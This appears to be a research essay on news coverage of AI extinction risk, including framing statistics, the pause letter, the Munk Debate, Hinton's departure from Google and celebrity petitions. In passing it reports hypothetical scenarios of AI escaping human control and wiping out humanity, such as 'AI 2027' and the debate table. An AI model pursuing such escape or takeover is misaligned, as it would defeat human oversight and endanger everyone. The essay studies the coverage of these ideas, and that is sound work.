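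*Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) has the longest series on risk, based on 1,116,091 online articles that mention generative AI and show some sign of being about policy. It gives monthly figures from November 2022 to June 2026 for a "risk and safety" frame, which covers harms, threats and safety risks as well as existential concerns. The figures have no stated unit, but they seem to measure emphasis rather than the number of articles, and they can be compared from month to month. The averages below combine months to make the pattern easier to see.

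| Period | Average monthly figure for "risk and safety" | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | 0.16 | ChatGPT came out on the 30th |
| March to May 2023 | 0.38 | Pause letter, op-ed, Hinton's warning, extinction statement |
| June to September 2023 | 0.40 | Aftermath of the statement |
| October 2023 to January 2024 | 1.26 | Britain's AI Safety Summit in early November |
| February to October 2024 | 0.66 | OpenAI fades from television |
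| September to November 2025 | 0.25 | New essays about AI doom |
| January to June 2026 | 0.32 | A brief rise in March |

The figure did not rise with the famous warnings of spring 2023. It fell slightly in May, when Hinton spoke out, and again in June, just after the extinction statement. It then roughly quadrupled between September and October, shortly before the British government's summit. The most likely reason is that governments were now acting, and any article naming the "AI Safety Summit" would contain the relevant vocabulary. The researchers' filter for policy stories would also have favoured articles about a summit over essays about extinction. Extinction was part of the summit story from the start, and the last headline in Nerlich's British survey, in *The Times*, was about Sunak's summit "to rein in 'existential' AI risk".

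In April 2024, after television coverage of OpenAI had faded, the figure was 0.80, about twice its level in the spring of 2023. So the emphasis on risk in policy stories outlasted the heavy television coverage of the company by at least several months. The figure eventually declined, and its average in the first half of 2026 was about half its 2024 average.

That average was still twice the figure for November 2022, as Downs would have predicted, though the comparison is shaky because it depends on a single month before ChatGPT. The case also differs from Downs's account, in which problems are usually at their worst before the public notices them. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, while the emphasis on risk fell. If each new technology made the old warning fresh again, the figure should have risen.

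### The doom stories of 2025

Some journalists thought the warnings had returned in the second half of 2025. An August magazine article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), described researchers close to fatalism. In April, a group of researchers had published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful within about two years and then wipes out humanity. The Future of Life Institute had also recently given every leading AI company a D or an F for its preparations against the most serious dangers. Nate Soares, quoted in the article, said there was no longer time to put adequate technical safeguards in place.

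In October 2025 the *New York Times* published *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (Witt, 2025), and the *Washington Post* ran an essay that asked whether AI would destroy us. A Fox News media column cited both and said that, after a year of cheerful stories about fun things to do with chatbots, everyone was suddenly in a "darker" twilight zone. Witt's essay quotes a 2024 interview in which Yoshua Bengio described losing sleep over the possibility that an AI might design a lethal pathogen. Witt also says that, since ChatGPT came out, he had been asking experts how much there was to fear. Because the essay relies on a year-old interview and a three-year-old question, its publication looks like a sign that editors had become more receptive to such warnings.

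However, Couaran and colleagues' series does not support the idea of a general revival. Its figure for October 2025 was 0.20, the lowest since December 2022. April 2025, when "AI 2027" appeared, was also a quiet month. The simplest explanation consistent with both the series and the Fox column is that a few prominent newspapers ran alarming essays while most policy coverage was about other things. Someone who reads both newspapers for work could easily see two essays in the same week as a trend. Alternatively, extinction stories may have increased but mostly lacked the policy terms the researchers searched for.

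The figure more than doubled in March 2026, from 0.24 to 0.52, then fell for three months in a row. A short spike like that usually follows an event, whereas an increase in editors' receptiveness should last longer. To show such an increase, a researcher would need to compare how many outlets covered similar warnings from equally well-known people in different years. The monthly figures don't allow that comparison, and because they include every kind of AI risk, they can't show whether the March spike was related to extinction.

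## Expert disagreement as the story

According to the conflict explanation, editors wanted the dispute over AI extinction risk at least as much as the warning itself. A repeated warning gets stale, but a dispute about it can produce new stories for as long as people keep answering one another. In 2023 the people who feared extinction from AI had well-qualified opponents, so reporters could easily find someone to quote on either side.

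### Reporting a disagreement and making it the story

A conflict frame presents a matter as a dispute between people or camps. *Finding frames with BERT* (2024), a paper about software that detects news frames, uses a very broad rule for recognising one. A paragraph counts if it refers to any negative interaction, such as a disagreement or a spat, "between two sides of any kind". Under this rule, a paragraph would count if a single sentence noted that some scientists think the risk is overblown.

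Any accurate story about AI extinction risk in 2023 had to mention that experts disagreed, so a mention alone does not make the dispute the subject of the story. A rough test is to remove the dispute and see what remains. Without the critics, the BBC's article on the extinction statement would still report that the heads of the leading AI companies had warned of extinction, whereas a story headlined "AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research" would have nothing left to report.

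According to the conflict explanation, editors prefer disputes to matters on which everyone agrees. Experts disagreed about warnings of extinction, but not about warnings of voice-cloning fraud, for example. On this account, extinction therefore received more coverage than the risks experts agreed on, and that coverage was more about who was attacking whom.

The first premise is plausible but poorly tested. Harcup and O'Neill list conflict as a news value, but they only looked at stories that editors had already chosen. The conclusion about quantity also looks doubtful. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, societal risks such as job losses came up about seven times as often as existential ones. That comparison is rough, because "societal risks" covers many harms and experts argue about some of those as well. The conclusion about the kind of coverage could still be right, and three disputes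 from 2023 help test it.

### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which warned about the environmental cost of large language models and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the letter's useful recommendations were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype".

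They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not be making such decisions, and they supported its call for systems to tell real media from synthetic media, which their own paper had proposed. But they thought the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary, and that talking about them drew attention away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws that made companies document their training data and held them responsible for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected, including gig workers and artists, to have a say.

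Both sides wanted more control over AI companies, but they disagreed about which dangers were real and who was responsible for them. Extinction was barely part of the dispute. The reply was a little unfair to claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because the letter had raised the spread of propaganda.

Most of the headlines were about the disagreement. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* was the most restrained. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* added the word "Fearmongering", and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* continued with "getting blasted by the very researchers it cites". None of this is false, and "fearmongering" is the researchers' own word. But the sentence Fox Business quoted to support its headline begins with the recommendations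 the researchers agreed with, and someone who read only the headline would not have known there were any.

The articles themselves were better. Reuters reported that Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Someone very worried about extinction could share this practical criticism.

The order of events weakens the conflict explanation. In their reply to the letter, Gebru and colleagues said they were dismayed by the "positive media coverage" it had already received. So the letter became news before its best-known critics had formally answered it, and at least some of the early coverage was friendly. Their reply gave outlets a second story that week, but it can't have caused the initial coverage.

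### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four scientists publicly debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in the Canadian series Munk Debates (*Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist (not Margaret Mitchell, who was involved in the argument over the pause letter), spoke against it. Three months earlier, somebody had put LeCun's name on the pause letter without his agreement, as PC Gamer noted.

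*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the disagreement. It is a forum post whose author openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark. The table below condenses part of von Wendt's summary.

| Question | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Melanie Mitchell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
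| Could AI escape human control? | Yes | No, because people won't build unsafe AI | No, because AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Could malicious people use AI to cause a catastrophe? | Yes | No, because others will have better AI | No, AI won't make existing threats much worse |
| What would taking the risk seriously do? | Help to prevent the worst | Hold back innovation | Distract from present harms |

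A motion with two sides can't capture how the speakers' views differed. On whether superhuman AI is coming, LeCun agreed more with his opponents, Bengio and Tegmark, than with his partner, Mitchell. He and Mitchell also had different reasons for voting no, and a company that followed LeCun's advice would annoy many of the people who shared Mitchell's worries. LeCun and his opponents disagreed partly about what "threat" meant. He thought engineers would make AI safe, while Bengio and Tegmark thought engineers would have to take the danger seriously to make it safe.

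Even a careful listener could misreport an expert's estimate. Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio wrote in to explain that the figure was for the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

The audience voted 67 to 33 per cent for the motion before the debate and 64 to 36 afterwards. The series awards victory to the side that gains votes, so the organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners. A headline from the Canadian outlet The Hub, which Munk Debates (2023) reposted, began "AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd". Both accounts are correct, but either one alone would give a reader a poor idea of the result.

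The summary with The Hub's headline also said that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes show only a net shift of three points, which could also result from 13 per cent moving one way and 10 per cent the other. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so people voted later by email, and von Wendt did not know how many had replied. A first tally had put the final vote for the motion at 61 per cent. The shift is too small and uncertain to show which side argued better or which was right.

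### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board explained very little, and many journalists described the crisis as a fight between directors who feared dangerous AI and an executive who wanted to sell AI quickly.

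They had some grounds for this. The board controlled a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity, not investors. Two of the directors who voted against Altman had links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI.

The better-supported explanation is that the directors no longer trusted Altman. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. OpenAI had commissioned the review and released only the summary, so the conclusion isn't definitive. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, later said he had withheld information from the board and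 misinformed it about the company's safety procedures. By her account safety did matter, but a director who thought AI could not cause extinction could have made the same complaint.

At least one outlet presented the crisis as a story about personalities rather than a conflict between safety and speed. Its headline of 23 November, included in NYU Stern's list of press coverage, begins "Huge egos are in play".

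Conflict clearly helped make this news, but the sudden sacking of the head of the world's best-known AI company would have led the business pages even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. The boardroom fight more likely brought extinction risk into the news than the reverse.

### Agreement as news

The extinction statement is the hardest case for the conflict explanation, because the Center for AI Safety wrote it to display agreement and editors evidently did not need a dispute to cover it. Roose's headline and the opening of his story describe a group of industry leaders issuing a warning together, and mention no opponent. *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, said that the statement "received widespread media coverage", although its writer struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

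The signatories were warning against their own products. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, whom Popular Science quoted, thought they were essentially saying "hold me back!" This is an odd thing for executives to do and it probably attracted editors, but it is a much better example of surprise than of conflict. Someone defending the explanation could reply that the statement contained a conflict of its own. But if one person's mixed motives count as a dispute between camps, almost any story will contain one, and the explanation can never be proved wrong.

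Agreement between rivals may also be more newsworthy than disagreement, because it is less common. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were competing for the same customers and researchers. A reporter who wanted a dispute could have looked for one among the signatories, since the statement was short enough for people with different fears and remedies to sign it.

Critics joined the coverage quickly, as they had with the pause letter. Both times the warning came before the dispute, which suggests that conflict did more to prolong the coverage and change its tone than to start it.

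Counting conflict frames week by week would be a better test, but no one seems to have done this for 2023 coverage of extinction risk. The closest figures come from Singapore, where a hand-coded sample of 336 articles about conversational AI in general, from three news websites, contained more conflict framing after ChatGPT's launch than before. Ryazanov and colleagues found that, after the launch, a larger share of mentions of AI came in sentences with quotations and comments, but people can be quoted without disagreeing. PsyPost's *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* describes a study of 584 articles published up to June 2023, in which coders looked for a "development" frame and a "crisis" frame, either of which could have included an article about scientists disagreeing.

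### People who fitted neither camp

One complaint about the two-camp story is that it left out everyone who worried about both present harms and extinction. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued for caring about both in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, which *Time* published four months after Yudkowsky's piece. *Popular Science* reported that Hendrycks, whose organisation released the extinction statement, thought it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

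Others accepted part of each side's case. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published by the research and teaching group fast.ai the day after the statement, agreed that recent progress might have raised the chance of a future AI wiping out humanity. It disputed only that preventing this should be a global priority. It argued that a "rogue human" with an AI system could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. A reporter sorting people into believers and sceptics would have had trouble classifying this position.

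The story of two hostile camps was at least partly accurate, though. Gebru and colleagues called the focus on hypothetical risks part of "a dangerous ideology". In June the scientific journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Omitting the middle position still matters, because it was reasonable and readers had little chance to consider it. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether stories about extinction made people care less about present harms.

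### Who gets to be a side

In an essay for Flux, Beatrice Dias criticised news outlets for turning mostly to industry leaders, computer scientists and officials and overlooking scholars, many of them women and people of colour, who had been documenting harm from AI for years. One of these scholars, Joy Buolamwini, had shown that facial recognition often failed on dark-skinned faces, with consequences that included wrongful arrests. Dias wrote that recent reports on AI's existential crisis did not mention this work and that Gebru's was "scarcely cited".

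Gebru and Bender made the news in spring 2023, including some headlines, but mainly for attacking the famous pause letter. If that pattern held more widely, the conflict frame brought these researchers attention they might not otherwise have had, while their own findings received less coverage than the dispute.

The media watchdog FAIR complained of nearly the opposite, too little conflict in coverage of AI regulation. *In AI Regulation Coverage, Media Let Lawmakers off the Hook* (Tveten, 2023) argued that reporters should have asked who benefited from delay instead of repeatedly describing Congress as struggling to understand the technology. The *New York Times* had reported in 2022 that 97 members of Congress owned stock in companies their committees could affect. Yet the *Times* later wrote that lawmakers had "leaned on" technology executives for guidance, which Tveten called a euphemism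 for lobbying.

Tveten's point also applies to coverage of extinction risk, though Tveten was not writing about it. Reporters can easily cover a dispute between two groups of scientists because both will talk. Conflicts of interest take more investigation to report, and they may matter more to what governments do.

### False balance

False balance means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one, as broadcasters did when they put a climate scientist against someone who denied the climate was warming. People on both sides accused the coverage of AI extinction risk of false balance.

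Some thought the coverage made a fringe view look respectable. A *Washington Post* article in July described the risk as coming from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argued that reporters should tell readers how much effective altruists and the related rationalist movement, both small communities, had shaped the discussion. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of ethicists thought that predictions of distant disaster, and "the media reporters who invite them", did the public a disservice.

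*Nature*'s editorial said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

The philosopher Price (2023) gave the fullest reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has very roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and Price suggested that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. By that standard, *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be almost certain that the danger was negligible before dismissing it, and Price thought they could not possibly have had the expertise for that. The people they dismissed also included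 mainstream figures such as Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had long warned about AI and who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021.

Price accepted that major figures stood on both sides, but argued that the two sides did not have the same burden of proof, because ignoring a real threat to everyone would do far more harm than worrying about a false one. If that is right, a story that treats the dispute as an even match may leave readers too calm, since an even split among experts over whether everyone might die would be very alarming.

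Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and so isn't neutral, but the argument about burdens of proof doesn't depend on who makes it. Its weakness is that almost any imagined catastrophe could meet a threshold as low as one in 10 million, and newspapers can't cover them all. Price's answer is to listen to experts, so the case rests on how many of them are worried and how good their reasons are, not on the scale of the risk alone. Editors also can't use Price's rule to decide how to divide a page between a possible catastrophe and a wrongful arrest that has already happened.

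Lists of signatories can't show whether reporters gave either side too much space. More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement when Roose reported on it, but nobody published a list of those who read it and declined. Judging balance would require a representative survey of researchers, a count of whom the newspapers quoted, and a decision about which fields count as expertise. Dias would probably have included sociologists and activists, while Price's examples are leading AI scientists.

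### The view from the *Bulletin*

The Columbia Journalism Review offered a simpler defence of covering the dispute. In its introduction to an interview with John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, it argued that experts might not agree that AI threatened human existence, but that the fact "they're debating it" seemed to make AI an existential question. Journalists might therefore have to get used to covering it as one.

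The existence of a debate is too generous a standard, because a few determined people can start a debate about anything. The standard works better if it also requires that the people debating know the subject and have reasons others can examine. Bengio and LeCun met that requirement, whichever of them was right.

Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's possible harms seriously and start managing them. He also said that scientists and policy experts differed significantly over whether and how soon machine superintelligence would arrive, and that the board that sets the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock had discussed those differences.

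His interviewer, Mike Laws, seemed to be looking for a conflict within the *Bulletin* itself. Laws suggested that Goudarzi had been sceptical about the extinction statement and had criticised AI's creators for warning about their own work, although veterans of the atomic bomb project had founded the magazine to do much the same. Mecklin replied that he saw no discontinuity. He said that Goudarzi's article had simply reported the statement and mentioned that people disagreed about the dangers, and that the magazine's writers had always disagreed with one another.

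## What famous names added

Nearly all newspaper readers in 2023 had heard of Elon Musk, but few could have named the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. If the prominence explanation is right, this difference in fame determined much of what got covered, and editors cared more about Musk's signature on the pause letter than about anything in its text.

### Fame, expertise and official standing

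The headline "X warns about AI" works equally well for a celebrity, a scientist or a chief executive, but each attracts editors for a different reason. Fame is how many people recognise a name. Expertise is knowledge that makes someone's judgement on a question more reliable than a stranger's. Official standing is the authority to speak for an institution or decide what it does. Only expertise bears directly on whether a warning is true, while standing helps if it comes with inside knowledge and fame doesn't help.

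The table gives rough judgements about five people as they were in the spring of 2023.

| Person | Fame | Expertise on AI | Official standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | Known worldwide | Funded AI companies, but not a researcher | Ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter |
| Steve Wozniak | Well known | Computer engineer, not an AI researcher | Apple co-founder with no say over AI laboratories |
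| Geoffrey Hinton | Modest outside his field until May | Very high on how the systems work | Gave up his position at Google |
| Sam Altman | Rising fast after ChatGPT | Ran a leading laboratory, but was not a leading researcher | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Low | Two decades of writing on this risk, of disputed value | Researcher at a small non-profit |

Expertise is the hardest quality to judge, because nobody has any experience of superhuman AI. Building neural networks and deciding what governments should do about them also take different knowledge, and Hinton told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not on policy.

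Someone can also become famous by giving up a position, as Hinton did when news broke that he had left Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* quotes his explanation that he could not discuss AI safety freely "as long as I'm paid by Google". *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023) reports that by 4 May, three days after the news, he was saying that Musk and the White House had asked for his advice.

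Altman's name mattered mostly because of his job. Fortune (2023) listed him first among the people who had not signed the pause letter but then signed the extinction statement. He had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune pointed out that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced.

### Musk and the pause letter

Many of the first headlines about the pause letter began with Musk's name, including Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) and Kelly's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* at CNN. In Fortune, Kahn (2023) opened with Musk and Wozniak, then mentioned more than 1,100 other signatories.

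The letter's text names none of them. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories, in a version from 5 May, begins with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman. Selman is a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society. Musk is fourth and Wozniak fifth. John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics with Hinton, is ninth.

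Musk did not help write the letter either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote it in consultation with experts, including Bengio and Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. So the headlines left out Bengio and Russell, who had advised on the text, and named Musk, who had only agreed with it. Headline writers would have had good reason to do this, since most readers would not have recognised a name like Bart Selman.

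Reuters later called the letter a "Musk-backed campaign". That was defensible, because the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. But Reuters first called the foundation the primary donor and had to correct the story. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

Some outlets kept Musk out of the headline. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* led with the number of signatories and their jobs, but put Musk first when it listed notable names. RTÉ's *Experts urge pause on training powerful AI systems* (2023) credited experts in the headline but began its story with "Elon Musk". These outlets evidently thought the story could run without his name in the headline, but it is much harder to know whether they would have run it without him at all.

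Musk's name also gave critics something to discuss besides AI. Tegmark had to deny that the campaign was Musk's attempt to slow down a competitor. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose research the letter cited, told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a warning about propaganda after a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter, which he owned. Neither point affects whether a pause was a good idea, but both gave reporters interesting material that a letter signed only by professors would not have provided.

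### The false signatures

False signatures were a serious problem because so much of the story was about who had signed. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, for Pirate Wires, that Altman and Bill Gates headed the list before the letter's official release. Altman's name was especially surprising because he was apparently asking his own company to stop work. The institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that it had removed them and tightened its checks. After the release, Altman's name appeared again, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared at the top of the list.

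The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the Guardian, also listed Chinese president Xi Jinping and LeCun, who publicly disagreed with the letter, among the fake signatures.

The institute said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before it was ready, and that people had "maliciously" added names. It stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up with its checks, and said it had directly verified the names near the top. A Reuters reporter separately confirmed the signatures of Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI.

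A handful of the more than one thousand names were known to be fake, but the people named in the headlines had really signed. The fakes mainly damaged trust in the list. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell they didn't believe any of it, and readers who had been impressed by the number of signatories couldn't check it themselves.

### The "godfather" leaves Google

Hinton had been called a godfather of his field for years before he left Google. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2016) called him "The Godfather of Deep Learning", after the method of training many-layered neural networks that he helped develop. He told the *Daily Telegraph* that the title left him "slightly embarrassed", according to the University of Toronto. By May 2023 most headlines had extended the title to AI as a whole, although WHDH, a Boston television station, ran a CNN report that called him an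 AI pioneer instead.

The label "the godfather of AI" was useful to editors because it gave readers who had never heard of Hinton a reason to listen to him. It also made the story sound like a father disowning his child. But it made him seem to have more authority over the field than he had. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and journalists called all three godfathers. LeCun thought fears of extinction were badly mistaken, so readers who trusted "the godfather of AI" would get a different answer depending on which one was speaking.

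Hinton announced his departure in an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz. Metz reported that Hinton's immediate worry was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet. Hinton also worried that AI would upend the job market. The third worry Metz reported was that future systems might threaten humanity, because they often learn unexpected behaviour and people were starting to let them run code that the systems had written themselves. Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so.

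Metz wrote of Hinton that "a part of him" now regretted his life's work. Other outlets soon dropped that qualification. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* said that he now regretted his work, and JOE (2023), a British news and entertainment site, said that he regretted his life's work. The headline by Prakash (2023), *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, attributed his regret to the difficulty of stopping "bad actors" from misusing AI. Hinton mentioned this difficulty to Metz, but Metz's article does not connect it with his regret.

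Even "a part of him" may have overstated Hinton's regret. In a question-and-answer session reposted by the blogger paserbyp (2023), Hinton said that the *Times* reporter had "tried very hard" to get him to express regrets and that he had eventually conceded "maybe I had slight regrets", but he added that he didn't really have any. Nineteen months later, CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reported that he would do the same research again in the same circumstances.

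An Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world*, said Hinton told the *Times* that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". In Metz's article, those words are quoted from the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed. McShane's (2023) headline, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton describes ‘nightmare scenario’ as he quits Google*, quoted him correctly but left out what he had also told the BBC, that this was "just a kind of worst-case scenario".

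Hinton himself complained on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. Hinton thought the company had acted very responsibly. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction also quotes later tweets in which he said he might have overreacted and was only "correcting a nuance".

His advice was less clear than his feelings. He told Metz that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. But he told the BBC, "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff", explaining that he expected far more benefits than risks in the short term. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that research should continue on systems of roughly the present size. But someone who read only one of the stories could easily have thought that he supported the pause letter or opposed it, depending on which story they read.

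Most of the headlines got the main point right, that a leading scientist had quit and was warning about AI. They were least accurate about his regret, which was the most dramatic part of the story but the least relevant to whether he was right.

### Was fame enough, and was it necessary?

Musk and Hawking had warned about AI for years without causing anything like the surge of 2023, so fame alone was not enough. Fame was not necessary either, because Yudkowsky was little known to the public and his prediction still reached the White House briefing room within a day.

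Fame could still have mattered by making coverage much more likely without guaranteeing it. Smoking, similarly, causes most cases of lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Yudkowsky had also gained some prominence from *Time* and the pause letter.

The headlines about the extinction statement are better evidence against the idea that coverage depended on famous names. The BBC and the Independent credited "experts", the *New York Times* "industry leaders", DW "top AI executives" and ABC News "AI leaders", all without naming anyone. Fortune named Altman in its headline, but the others apparently thought it enough that the signatories understood AI or ran the companies building it.

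Several days after the pause letter, 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI released their own letter about the risks of AI. Metz mentions it and notes that the group included Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The signatories had expertise and some official standing, but none was nearly as famous as Musk. The BBC's story about Hinton mentioned the pause letter and Musk's signature but not the AAAI letter. If the same was true across the press, it would be good evidence that Musk's name made a difference. However, no one seems to have counted, and the AAAI letter also had the disadvantage of coming second.

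### Royals against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a new statement, this time signed by celebrities from well outside technology. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction listed possible human extinction last, after risks that included economic obsolescence and lost freedoms.

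The signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. According to an Associated Press report by O'Brien (2025), *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, the organisers wanted Bannon and Beck in order to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters. Tegmark told O'Brien that the argument had been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism had now gone mainstream.

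The list of names under the headline of the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), starts with Bengio and Hinton. Prince Harry and Meghan are not in that list but appear further down as "digital safety advocates". The institute's website now dates the release to March 2026.

Journalists gave Prince Harry and Meghan Markle more prominence. The Associated Press report, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* all name at least one of the couple in the headline, but only Bloomberg's headline names a scientist who works on AI. This is strong evidence that fame affects how editors present a warning,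 because they could have named Bengio, Hinton or Russell and mostly did not.

Fortune's online version of O'Brien's headline adds that the signatories wanted a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world". This overstates the source, whose introduction presents extinction as one of several possibilities. Some of the celebrities had entirely different worries. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads".

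The celebrities do not seem to have brought attention back to its 2023 level. In the monthly figures from Couaran and colleagues, policy stories emphasized risk less that autumn than in the spring of 2023. The statement came out late in October, so the monthly average could hide a short burst of stories about it. But if fame were the main cause of coverage, a duke, a duchess and more than 800 other public figures should have had a clearer effect.

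Famous names may have done more for the petition itself. The Future of Life Institute's website now lists 134,015 signatures on the superintelligence statement and 31,810 on the pause letter. Almost nine in ten of the pause letter's signatures (27,565) came in its first few weeks, by 5 May 2023, while it was in the news.

### Who usually speaks in stories about AI

Famous signatories are unusual. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examines whose views newspapers ordinarily report. The researchers collected 2,594 articles published from November 2020 to November 2022 in one serious newspaper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They kept the 1,588 that offered some interpretation of AI, and eleven trained coders recorded each interpretation and who had voiced it. The researchers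 use "standing" to mean having one's interpretation reported.

Journalists supplied 62.6 per cent of the interpretations, people from business 13.4 per cent, scientists 11.5 per cent, experts from outside science 6.3 per cent and politicians 3.2 per cent. Among the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, about 36 per cent came from people in business and about 31 per cent from scientists.

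A computer program produced a very different ranking, with politicians first at 32.8 per cent and journalists at 14.6 per cent. The program looked for named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence. It could therefore count a minister who only visited a laboratory, and it missed most reporters because they seldom name themselves. The human coding is a better guide to who was heard. The paper reports no significant difference between the two sets of shares, but its test figures imply a large one.

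The 2018 British study that Nielsen co-wrote concluded that industry dominated the discussion and called for "a wider range of voices". Zai and colleagues therefore expected scientists to come well behind business, but found them close behind.

Their articles stop 13 days before ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show who spoke in 2023, but they help explain why that year's warnings seemed so odd. When business people and scientists made sweeping claims about AI in the earlier articles, they were mostly enthusiastic. Gloomier predictions came more often from campaigners, citizens and other outsiders. In 2023, the kinds of people reporters already quoted most began to say the opposite of what readers were used to hearing from them, which would have been surprising even if none of them had been famous.

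### Who pays for the warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book about coverage of the technology industry, wrote the Freethink article that urged reporters to mention the rationalist and effective altruist movements. She argued that stories also rarely named the movements' three biggest funders: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who is now a convicted felon. By her account, their money supported hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She also pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, which many people think of as a small non-profit, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

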